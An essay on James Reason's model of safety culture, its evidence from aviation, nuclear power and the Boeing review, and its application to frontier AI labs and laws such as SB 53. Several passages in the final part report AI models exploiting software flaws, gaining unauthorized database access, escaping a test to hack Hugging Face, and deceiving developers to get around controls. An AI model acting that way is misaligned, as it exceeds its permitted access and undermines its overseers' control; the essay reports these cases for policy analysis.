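# James Reason's five components of safety culture as a checklist for AI labs

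## The five components and how they depend on one another

Safety culture is the shared values, beliefs and practices that determine how an organization treats its hazards. In 1997 the British psychologist James Reason argued that managers can build one deliberately. He named four parts (a reporting culture, a just culture, a flexible culture and a learning culture) and said that together they produce a fifth, an informed culture, which he equated with safety culture. Much of the practice behind the model came from aviation and nuclear power. Writers on AI safety now propose similar tests for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

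Reason (1938–2025) began by studying everyday errors such as spilt tea and forgotten keys, which he asked students to record in diaries in the late 1970s, as his colleague John Wreathall (2025) recalls in *Professor James T. Reason C.B.E. 1938-2025*. He then turned to errors in a run of disasters that included the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Early accounts blamed each disaster on human error, and Reason looked for the organizational causes behind the error.

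The term "safety culture" also dates from Chernobyl. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the accident, expanded on it in 1988, and defined it in the IAEA report *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get the attention they warrant "as an overriding priority". Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, dates this definition to 1988, but his endnote cites the 1991 report, and the IAEA (1998) gives the same sequence of 1986, 1988 and 1991. Reason complained that the definition set out an ideal without the means of reaching it, and his four components are his attempt to supply those means.

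### Organizational accidents and the Swiss cheese model

In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) distinguishes individual accidents from organizational ones. In an individual accident, the person who makes the error is often the one who suffers, as on a building site. Organizational accidents are rare and severe. They have many causes, spread across people and levels of an organization, and happen despite several layers of defence. These layers include hardware, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, as well as procedures, training and the operators themselves.

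Reason pictures each layer of defence as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that represent weaknesses and that open, close and move about. A hazard does damage only when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are errors and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another to finish a test. Active failures usually affect the defences only briefly. The other holes come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by design, management or maintenance decisions. Latent conditions, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or understaffing that keeps every shift in a hurry, can go unnoticed for years. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, adds that the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken, and that managers can find and fix a latent condition before an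 accident, but nobody can predict what form the next active failure will take.

The Swiss cheese model spread widely. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who in 2000 called it the "common language" for understanding complex accidents. But it has limits as an analytical tool. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups it with the much older domino model as a chain-of-events model, and cautions that the assumptions in any such model shape what investigators find.

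The slices sit in different parts of the organization, so a faulty valve or a badly trained shift weakens only one or two of them. Reason argues that only something equally widespread could weaken them all, and that culture is the most likely candidate. A poor culture leads to more errors and violations at the front line. It also leads to more latent conditions, since people who do not appreciate a danger will skimp on the equipment and training that guard against it. Reason thinks its worst effect is that it lets known gaps stay open. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office. The group treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, but something else always seemed more pressing.

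Reason gives no numbers for this argument, but a simple calculation illustrates it. Suppose a plant has four layers, and each has an open hole 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The holes are then all open at once one time in 100 million. If a poor culture raises the figure for every layer to 10 per cent, they are all open one time in 10,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

The claim that *only* culture can do this is harder to defend, since a tight budget or a fixed deadline also reaches every layer. Reason can keep the claim because he counts time pressure and cost-cutting among the "cultural drivers" of accidents, which is a very broad use of the word "culture". His evidence is also mostly case history. He notes that in 1995 a passenger's risk of a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines. He credits culture with most of the difference, but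 does not separate its effect from that of money, equipment or national conditions. Chernobyl is a stronger case. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes the IAEA advisory group's later finding that the accident "can be said to have flowed from deficient safety culture", both at the plant and in the bodies that designed and regulated Soviet reactors.

### Four components that produce a fifth

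In Reason's account, four of the five cultures produce the fifth, the informed culture. Many readers meet the five in a list that doesn't show this relationship. For example, the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an industry and government safety initiative, lists them together as the components of a safety culture.

| Component | Meaning | What it rests on |
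|---|---|---|
| Informed culture | Those who run a system have current knowledge of what determines its safety | The four components below |
| Reporting culture | People are willing to report their own errors and near misses | Trust, and therefore a just culture |
| Just culture | People are trusted and encouraged to report, and know which acts will still bring punishment | An agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable acts |
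| Flexible culture | Control can pass to the experts on the spot in an emergency and return to the hierarchy afterwards | Respect for skill, training and shared assumptions |
| Learning culture | The organization has the willingness and competence to draw the right conclusions from safety information, and the will to make major reforms | Good information, and managers who act on it |

To stay wary of a hazard, people need information about it. In a well-defended industry, accidents are too rare to provide it. Reason puts the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation at around one per million departures, steady for 25 years, so year-to-year changes are mostly noise. The information has to come instead from regular checks on the system and from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

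*Early Warning*, an article on confidential reporting, describes a near miss that, if reported, could have warned other crews. In 1974 two American crews misread the same chart, six weeks apart, and each began to descend too early towards a mountain. The first crew saw the mountain in clear weather and corrected the mistake, but the second was in cloud and crashed. The first crew's experience came to light only in the inquiry after the crash.

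Safety information depends on reports. Reports of one's own errors depend on trust, and trust depends on how the organization handles blame. Reason's foreword to the aviation roadmap describes the same chain starting from blame. Once people agree which acts deserve blame, most unsafe acts become safe to report, and the reports give the organization a memory it can learn from. A company that introduces a reporting form without changing how it disciplines people has skipped the steps that reporting depends on. Flexible culture is somewhat separate because it depends more on respect for expertise than on reports.

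### What makes people report

Few people enjoy confessing. Reporting means extra work, often with no sign that anyone will act on it, and it may get the reporter or a colleague into trouble. Reason's 1997 chapter draws five design factors from the reporting systems of NASA and British Airways:

1. Indemnity against disciplinary proceedings, as far as is practicable.
2. Confidentiality, or the removal of identifying details.
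3. Separation of the body that collects and analyses reports from any body that can punish.
4. Rapid, useful and intelligible feedback to the people who report.
5. Ease of making the report.

Indemnity, confidentiality and separation exist to create trust. Feedback and ease give people a reason to bother.

A reporting system can be confidential without being anonymous. Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, on whose work Reason relies, point out that analysts cannot go back to an anonymous reporter with questions, and that managers can easily dismiss unsigned reports as the work of troublemakers. In a small company, colleagues can often guess who wrote a report anyway. O'Leary and Chappell prefer a system that knows the reporter's identity at first and removes it later. In a national scheme, that means removing the date, time, flight number and airline as well as the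 names.

O'Leary and Chappell also warn that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. If an organization disciplines even one person because of their own report, the useful reports may stop. Or people may keep filing reports but leave out the human details that matter most. A steady count of reports is therefore weak evidence of a healthy system.

Reporting alone may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Reason cites a Swedish study, mainly of individual accidents, in which workers made more suggestions under a new reporting scheme but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up study, workers were trained to recognize and interpret critical incidents, and the severity of injuries fell by 56 per cent, but the frequency of accidents did not fall. Reason concludes that people need to know what counts as an incident before they can report one.

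### Where to draw the line on blame

A just culture differs from a "no-blame" culture. Reason rejects a blanket amnesty because a few acts are reckless or malicious, and colleagues usually know who habitually bends the rules. Watching those people get away with it damages faith in the whole system. He also rejects the opposite extreme, which he illustrates with a 1978 case in which the English judge Lord Denning held that in some jobs a single failure to meet the required standard could justify dismissal. Reason replies that every pilot errs eventually, so under that principle every pilot would be sacked.

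His alternative is a decision tree, which an organization applies separately to each unsafe act in an accident or serious incident:

1. **Intention.** Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, this is sabotage or something close to it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. **Drugs and alcohol.** Was the person under the influence of an unauthorized substance? A medical reason reduces the blame. On a descent towards Nairobi, a Boeing 747 co-pilot misheard a cleared height of 7,500 feet as 5,000, which was below the level of the airfield. The crew broke out of cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground. The co-pilot had been dosing himself for a tapeworm, and the drugs caused drowsiness.
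3. **Rule-breaking.** Did the person knowingly violate safe procedures? If the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may be reckless. If they were not, the system induced the violation.
4. **The substitution test.** Would someone else with similar training and experience have behaved any differently? If probably not, blame is out of place. If so, the next question is whether poor training or selection explains the error. The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would fail the substitution test, but he was largely self-taught and badly supervised, so the fault lay mainly with the system.
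5. **History.** Has the person made such errors before? A record of them may call for retraining or a different job. It does not make this error any more culpable.

The substitution test comes from Neil Johnston, a human factors specialist and airline training captain. Reason suggests applying a version of it by asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same. Peers belong in the process because they know what the work is really like.

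The hardest cases involve broken rules. Reason works through one in his 1998 paper, using two scenarios from David Marx, an aircraft engineer with legal training. In the first, a technician inspecting a fuselage for cracks at night wheels out a work stand and sets up bright lights, as the airline requires, but still misses a crack. In the second, a technician walks underneath the aircraft with a hand-held flashlight, about two metres from the rivets, and misses the same crack. Reason adds a third technician, who also uses a flashlight, but does so because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short-handed and the aircraft is about to leave.

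The outcome is the same in all three cases. The first technician did everything reasonable and is blameless. The second cut corners to save effort and made missing the crack much more likely. The third broke the same rule as the second, but Reason calls this a "necessary" violation, meaning that the work could not otherwise get done, and he holds the company ultimately responsible. Judges therefore have to ask why each person acted as they did, because the harm and the broken rule are not enough to determine blame. The third case also shows why reporting and justice depend on each other. Unless the technician feels able to admit to inspecting by flashlight, managers may never connect the missing equipment with the missed crack.

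People who accept all of this still disagree about which unsafe acts to punish. Reason treats sabotage and recreational substance abuse as clearly punishable, but leaves a grey area that includes possible negligence. Marx's approach, as the Global Aviation Information Network describes it, would punish only employees who consciously take an unjustified risk, and not those who should have known of a danger but didn't. The dispute may affect few cases, since Reason estimates that 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. But that estimate is based on experience in aviation, and it counts the verdicts of people who were already judging in this way.

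### Who decides in an emergency, and who acts afterwards

The case for a flexible culture comes from researchers at Berkeley who studied "high-reliability organizations", which do dangerous work under pressure with very few serious failures. On a US Navy aircraft carrier, rank and standard procedures govern routine work. But when some 70 of the ship's 90 aircraft were away on missions, the researchers saw authority move to whoever had the skill, with senior non-commissioned officers advising commanders and guiding lieutenants. At an air traffic control centre, a sudden shift in the wind forced controllers to reroute aircraft around three major airports and several smaller airfields. The most experienced controllers led the decision-making while their supervisors stood back. In both places, the usual hierarchy returned once the pressure eased.

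The organizational theorist Karl Weick argues that an organization must centralize before it can be flexible. Centralizing gives its people shared assumptions, so they can later act separately but consistently in situations that no rule foresaw. Weick also recommends teams of people with different backgrounds, who notice different things, and a habit of telling "war stories", which replace trial and error where an error could be fatal. Reason also recommends investing heavily in first-line supervisors, because they are the people who take over.

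Reason calls the evidence convincing, but that seems generous. The researchers chose organizations because they had succeeded, so their work cannot show how many failed organizations were just as flexible. The examples also come largely from the armed forces. Even the civilian nuclear plant in the research employed many people from the nuclear Navy, and a workforce without that shared discipline might find the switch much harder.

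Learning culture gets the shortest treatment of the four. Reason breaks it into observing, reflecting, creating and acting, and thinks the first three are fairly easy but that organizations fail at acting. His example is again Barings, whose managers had the information and did nothing with it. In his 2000 article, he describes how high-reliability organizations do better by treating one failure as a sign of others like it and reforming the system instead of making a local repair. But he offers no mechanism comparable to the five reporting factors or the decision tree. He admits that a book can do little to give senior managers the will to act, beyond warning them that an accident can destroy a company.

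### Culture as something an organization has

All of this assumes that managers can change a culture, which many scholars doubt. Reason observes that managers and consultants tend to see culture as something an organization *has*, namely its structures, controls, policies and practices. Academics, he says, tend to see it as something an organization *is*, which emerges from the values and beliefs of all its members and which managers can't simply install. Reason sides with the managers, citing the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, whose research suggested that adults' values hardly ever change in the way someone else plans, while collective practices do respond to changes in structure.

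One of Reason's examples, from the Royal Navy, supports his case. Between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, crews polished the watertight doors of their warships until the doors no longer kept out water. Britain was at peace with the major powers, steam had left sailors with too little work, and a gleaming ship was the surest way to get promoted. Beliefs about what made a good ship had followed the rewards, and managers can change what they reward.

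The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein defines culture as a group's learned "basic assumptions", which is closer to the second view, but one of his examples supports both. Schein (2014) describes a hospital where rules and persuasion had failed to get enough doctors to wash their hands. Someone finally asked the doctors, sincerely, why they didn't. They cited inconvenience and lost time, and their answers led to the easy-to-use dispensers now on hospital walls. The remedy was a practical measure of the kind Reason favours, but nobody found it until someone asked how the doctors saw their own work.

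The IAEA had already tried to combine the two views. It called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural", warned that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, and proposed using visible practices as evidence of underlying attitudes. Reason reaches a similar position. He warns managers against simply counting off the parts and concedes that a safety culture is ultimately something an organization is. But he insists that the organization must first have the components, because he thinks people who act differently come to think differently. Hofstede's research supports the idea that practices are easier to change than values, but Reason cites no study showing that changed practices lead to changed beliefs.

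## What the record in aviation and nuclear power shows

The evidence on whether Reason's components make organizations safer comes from counts of safety reports, before-and-after studies of new reporting schemes, comparisons between organizations, and investigations of single companies. Report counts are the most plentiful, but they show the least about how safe an organization is.

### ASRS and BASIS

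In 1974, a plane crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance. Another crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the earlier crew's airline had told its own pilots about the misunderstanding, but no system existed for telling other airlines. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funds ASRS but asked NASA to run it because NASA plays no part in enforcement.

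A pilot who reports a violation to ASRS can escape the penalty for it, though not the finding that a violation took place. Under the rule that Reason quotes in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the FAA imposes no fine and suspends no licence if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
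- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days.

A just culture needs an agreed line like this, but this one is strict. Read literally, it does not protect Reason's third technician, who inspected a fuselage by flashlight because the proper equipment was broken. That violation was deliberate, although Reason would hold the company responsible for it.

ASRS analysts first screen out reports of accidents and crimes, and those with no safety content. They code the rest, remove the reporter's identity and telephone the reporter to confirm this. After a quality check, they enter the information in a database and destroy the original report. If a report points to a continuing hazard, such as an incorrect chart, the staff alert whoever is responsible, but they cannot force anyone to act. In 1994, 65 per cent of their alerts and notices received a response.

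British Airways built its own reporting system, BASIS. Flight crew must report safety-related events, and their reports are not anonymous. The airline promises not to discipline people over reported incidents, except in rare cases where no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have acted as they did. This test is more lenient than the FAA's because a prudent employee may sometimes break a rule on purpose.

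In 1992 the airline added a voluntary, confidential questionnaire about human factors, which drew 550 usable responses in its first year. The first version asked pilots to classify their own errors as slips or mistakes. Many did not understand this technical distinction well, and some found the questions too negative. In 1995 the airline switched to open questions and left the classification to about a dozen volunteer analysts from its flight crews.

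### What report counts measure

Both systems attract large numbers of reports. ASRS received about 400 a month at first and more than 30,000 in all of 1995. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 106,087 for 2023, or 8,841 a month. By April 2026 ASRS was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February. At British Airways, the number of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds from the first half of 1993 to the first half of 1995.

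Reason takes these figures as signs that both schemes work. They are good evidence that people are willing to report, but the number of reports also depends on how many hazardous events occur. Suppose an airline has 1,000 such events in a year and its crews report one in ten, so it receives 100 reports. If the number of events then halves and crews report four in ten, it receives 200. Reports doubled even though the airline became safer, and they could also double if it became more dangerous. More flights also mean more reports, and the waiver gives pilots a reason to file other than sharing lessons.

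People who run reporting schemes also face this ambiguity. NASA called the surge in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. By contrast, monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) scheme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the season, better safety or lower participation could explain the fall. NASA does not verify the reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it describes the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented as "unknowable".

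The fall in high-risk reports at British Airways is more persuasive, because a greater willingness to report would normally push that number up. But the airline assigned the risk ratings itself, partly by estimating how likely each event was to happen again, and Reason does not compare it with other airlines. British Airways also scanned the flight data recorder from every flight for events outside safe limits, which did not depend on anyone's willingness to report. A fall in those events would have been stronger evidence, but Reason's chapter gives no figures for them.

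### Before and after a new reporting scheme

The Swedish study that Reason cites tested reporting more directly. Neither the reporting scheme nor the later training significantly reduced the frequency of accidents, although injuries became less severe after the training. These results are evidence against the claim that more reporting means fewer accidents. However, Reason cites the study only through a 1993 review, and the study mainly concerned individual accidents, so it is weak evidence about organizational ones.

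*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes a two-year study of an anonymous organization with 1,400 employees, 400 of them front-line operators. At first, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a reminder, coaching or retraining. About six months in, the organization let operators report instead to a safety staff of fellow operators, who kept their names confidential. Dekker and Laursen interviewed operators before and after the change and read incident reports from both periods.

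The number of reports rose and their content improved, as Reason would expect. But under the old system, many operators had been eager to confess rather than silent from fear, because a quick admission ended the manager's questions and could keep the matter from the regulator. One operator admitted that, encouraged by the line manager, they had not told the truth about an incident. Managers received reports but learned little from them. Under the new system, investigators asked why an action had made sense at the time and looked for conditions that could lead any operator to make a mistake.

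Operators said the chance to "make a difference" was their main reason for reporting more, ahead of the lack of punishment. This suggests that, of Reason's five reporting factors, feedback matters at least as much as indemnity. But the organization changed several things at once, including who received the reports and what operators were asked, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers also worked closely with the new safety staff. They did not try to show a fall in accidents, because they consider serious incidents in very safe systems too rare for a count to be useful. They also cite a review of 58 studies of safety interventions, which found the effects on organizational learning too confounded to demonstrate.

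### Comparing airlines and nuclear plants

In 1995, an airline passenger's chance of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best. Reason claims that culture explains "the lion's share" of this 42-fold difference. His reasoning is that airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards.

Reason did not measure any airline's culture, so this is an argument by elimination. It does not rule out other explanations, such as the quality of airports, the strictness of regulators, or chance. If every airline had the same risk of one fatal accident per million departures, an airline with 500,000 departures would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident. Two equally safe airlines of that size could easily have very different records.

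Researchers who measure safety culture find more modest effects. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarizes earlier meta-analyses, in which organizations with better scores on safety culture surveys had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 in size, which means that culture might account for 5 to 15 per cent of the variation (the square of the correlation). These figures do not support Reason's phrase "the lion's share", but they do not refute it either, because surveys may capture culture poorly and the gap between the best and worst airlines is a different quantity.

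Such evidence was once scarce in nuclear power. An older review on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found it easier to find for chemical plants. Morrow and her colleagues, from the NRC and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, helped to fill the gap with a survey in the summer of 2010 of 63 sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the United States. They invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers and received 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. The final analysis used 60 questions on nine topics, including management commitment, training quality and willingness to raise concerns. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010, and again in 2011.

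Sites with higher overall scores did significantly better on six of the 11 measures in 2010 and on seven in 2011. The significant correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 in size, meaning that the scores accounted for 7 to 21 per cent of the variation in those measures. For unplanned emergency shutdowns of a reactor, the correlation was 0.37 in the year of the survey and 0.27 the year after. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 such tests, so it is unlikely to explain all 13.

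The reason for the correlations is less certain. Several of the measures count problems that NRC inspectors had linked to wider weaknesses, which the NRC considers related to safety culture, so the correlations may partly reflect staff and inspectors sharing the same view of a plant. A difficult year could also lower the staff's opinion of their plant, in which case poor performance would cause the low scores. Morrow and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. They also found no significant correlation between the overall score and the rate of industrial accidents in either year. This fits Reason's distinction between individual and organizational accidents, but organizational accidents are so rare that the study had to rely on lesser events in their place.

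Managers need to know whether a safety culture survey would warn them of a coming disaster. In 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well at its Snorre Alpha platform. Gas engulfed the platform but did not ignite (Wackers and Coeckelbergh 2008). Most of the staff left by helicopter, while about 35 stayed and regained control, breaking several safety regulations to do so. Workers had answered a safety culture survey the year before, and Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compares its results with two investigations of the blowout to judge how well such surveys predict trouble.

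*Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examines whether safety surveys gave warning of three major close calls in the Norwegian offshore industry. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year earlier, and changes in the scores over time were so small that they might not have prompted managers to act. The researchers call their results inconclusive. Three cases are too few to show that surveys are useless, but they show that a major close call can follow a survey with no obvious warning in it.

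### The expert panel on Boeing

Investigators who study one company closely can see how its practices work, which they can't learn from report counts and average scores. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress ordered an expert review of safety management in the design and production of large airliners. The FAA convened a panel in March 2023, and the panel's findings on Boeing appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees.

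The panel used Reason's five components as its model of safety culture. Boeing had already adopted them, but the panel found Boeing's implementation "inadequate and confusing". The panel did not issue a separate finding for each component, and most of its evidence concerns reporting and just culture. The table below sorts the relevant observations by component.

| Component | What the panel observed at Boeing |
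|---|---|
| Reporting culture | Employees did not know which reporting system to use, distrusted the anonymity of the company's "Speak Up" portal and preferred to tell their managers. They did not always learn what came of a report. |
| Just culture | Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate reports from their own staff. Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. |
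| Informed culture | Boeing described this mainly as a duty to complete training. People at all levels lacked awareness of the company's safety metrics. |
| Flexible culture | Employees were less able to identify examples of this in their daily work than examples of reporting or just culture. |
| Learning culture | Employees had the same difficulty here, and many doubted that the company's safety initiatives would last. |

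Concerns that Boeing employees raised with their managers did not consistently enter the company's safety management system, and the panel could not verify that anyone resolved them systematically. Telling a manager can be an effective way to raise a concern, but if the concern never enters the system, the company might deal with each problem locally and never notice a pattern.

The risk of retaliation was especially serious for the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect work on the FAA's behalf under an organization designation authorization. Boeing had reorganized their management to protect their independence. The panel judged the new structure better, but found that it still made retaliation possible through salaries and furlough rankings. Product safety made up only about 4 per cent of executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

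Boeing's version of informed culture shows that a company can adopt a component's name without its meaning. Reason meant that the people who manage and operate a system know what currently determines its safety. Boeing counted how many employees had completed its safety management training, but those figures did not measure competence. Reason had warned against this kind of box-ticking.

The panel did not investigate the 737 MAX crashes, so its report cannot show that weak components of safety culture caused them. It also examined no other manufacturer, and a company with a better safety record might have some of the same faults. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a paper on the Norwegian petroleum industry, warns that investigators may stop looking for causes once they have blamed a poor culture. It adds that such verdicts may have encouraged companies to focus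 on enforcing compliance.

The Boeing panel largely avoided this problem by identifying specific arrangements the company could change. For example, it recommended making investigations independent enough for employees to trust that they would not face retaliation. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone (*Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

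## The case for using the components on AI labs, and its limits

The AI policy researcher David Manheim argued in a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, that most other safety measures depend on culture. In his view, audits and standards can help a company whose people care about safety, but they turn into box-ticking if people do not care. As examples of this failure, he gives the audits of fraudulent companies and the car makers that cheated on emissions tests.

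Manheim also explained why AI companies would struggle to build such a culture. Safety cultures usually depend on agreement about the risks, which AI researchers lack. People pay more attention to a danger when they face it constantly or suffer from failures themselves, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Safety cultures also rely on routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with present hazards. AI companies took many of their habits from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups, which prize speed.

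The contrast with older industries is less sharp than this suggests. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, but the people who design and certify aircraft do not, and many latent conditions start with them. In this respect, a lab's staff resemble Boeing's engineers more than airline pilots. Some AI risks are also no longer hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Labs therefore have present hazards to build routines around.

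Manheim proposed three partial substitutes for the missing routines: risk analysis, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system fail) and audits. A lab can repeat all three for every new model, so they could become habits. But the proposal is partly circular, because audits are most useful where a safety culture already exists. Manheim answers that an audit can at least make a lack of safety common knowledge. Regular audits might also change attitudes, if Reason is right that changed practices lead to changed beliefs.

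Other writers on AI have drawn on individual parts of the older safety literature. Roel Dobbe wrote about just culture in 2022, Siméon Campos and colleagues included a speak-up culture in their 2025 framework for managing AI risk, and the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* discussed latent weaknesses.

### Five questions for a lab

The questions in the table below adapt Reason's text to a frontier lab. Reason did not write them, and they are untested as a measure of safety.

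| Component | Question for a lab | Evidence that would answer it | How to pass on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed culture | Do the people who approve a release know the current weaknesses of the model and its safeguards? | Interviewed separately, they describe the same open problems as the testing team's records | Count how many staff have completed safety training |
| Reporting culture | Do staff report their own errors and near misses, such as a test run with the wrong permissions? | A large share of the events found in system logs also appear in staff reports | Open a hotline and publish the number of reports |
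| Just culture | Do staff know which acts will bring punishment, and do managers keep to that line? | Past decisions, with names removed, and the later pay and promotion of people who reported | Adopt a no-retaliation policy but let managers investigate complaints about themselves |
| Flexible culture | Can the engineer on duty stop a training run or disable a model without waiting for an executive? | Drills, and real stops that proved unnecessary but brought no penalty | Grant the authority in a document that nobody has ever used |
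| Learning culture | Have safety findings changed a release date, a design or a budget? | A trail from each finding to a change, and a later check that the change worked | Write a review of each incident and close it with a local repair |

Most of this evidence compares what people say with something they do not control. Logs are especially useful because software that runs an AI agent can record each action the agent takes. Suppose one quarter's logs show 50 cases of an agent using access it should not have had, and staff reported 20 of them, or 40 per cent. The next quarter's logs show 30 cases, and staff reported 18, or 60 per cent. There were fewer hazardous events and staff reported a larger share of them, but a count of reports alone would make this improvement look like a decline. However, someone has to search the logs, and they will find only the kinds of event they look for.

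### What California and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places further duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

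The law's definition of a critical incident leaves out most near misses. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm:

- death or injury from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour);
- death or injury from loss of control of a model;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

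The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If a model broke into another company's servers during a test but injured nobody and did limited damage, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in this way.

SB 53 does more for reporting inside a company. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for serious concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The monthly updates are the kind of feedback Reason recommended. The law also bans retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same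 without the report.

These protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the result mixed, because an ideal law would protect everyone able to spot a reasonable risk. The channel is also meant for warnings about serious danger or lawbreaking by the company. It offers little to an engineer who wants to admit to misconfiguring a test, the kind of report Reason's reporting culture depends on.

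SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that will implement it, and comply with the framework. It does not require developers to maintain a safety culture. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue.

The European Union's rules come closer to Reason's model. Providers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code, which the Commission accepts as adequate for this purpose, according to European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code includes a measure to promote a "healthy risk culture". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the code's examples, which include:

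- leaders who set the tone;
- incentives and independence that discourage staff from taking excessive risks and encourage unbiased assessments;
- internal reporting channels that people use and that get an appropriate response.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also states in its recitals that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. According to the law firm BCLP, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so a break-in that SB 53 doesn't cover might still be reportable in Europe. But the experts who led the chapter's drafting warned that whistleblower protection in Europe still had gaps, and asked for a dedicated reporting channel at the EU's AI Office.

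Both sets of rules were still in place in autumn 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft bill in Congress proposed in June to override state AI laws for three years, but in November Ziosi described California as still implementing SB 53. OpenAI had opposed that law. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that the company asked the state in August to strengthen the law, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

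By September the signatories of the EU code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Whether culture is a tool

Reason warned that managers can never consider error management finished. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that an organization cannot deploy a safety culture. In the paper's view, culture grows out of an organization's history and power relations, and its elements do not reduce risk by predictable amounts. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision holds depends on the organization having already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

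Their main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Some engineers had warned repeatedly about launching in temperatures colder than the rockets were designed for. They could speak up, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Appointing an official critic can fail in the same way. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality.

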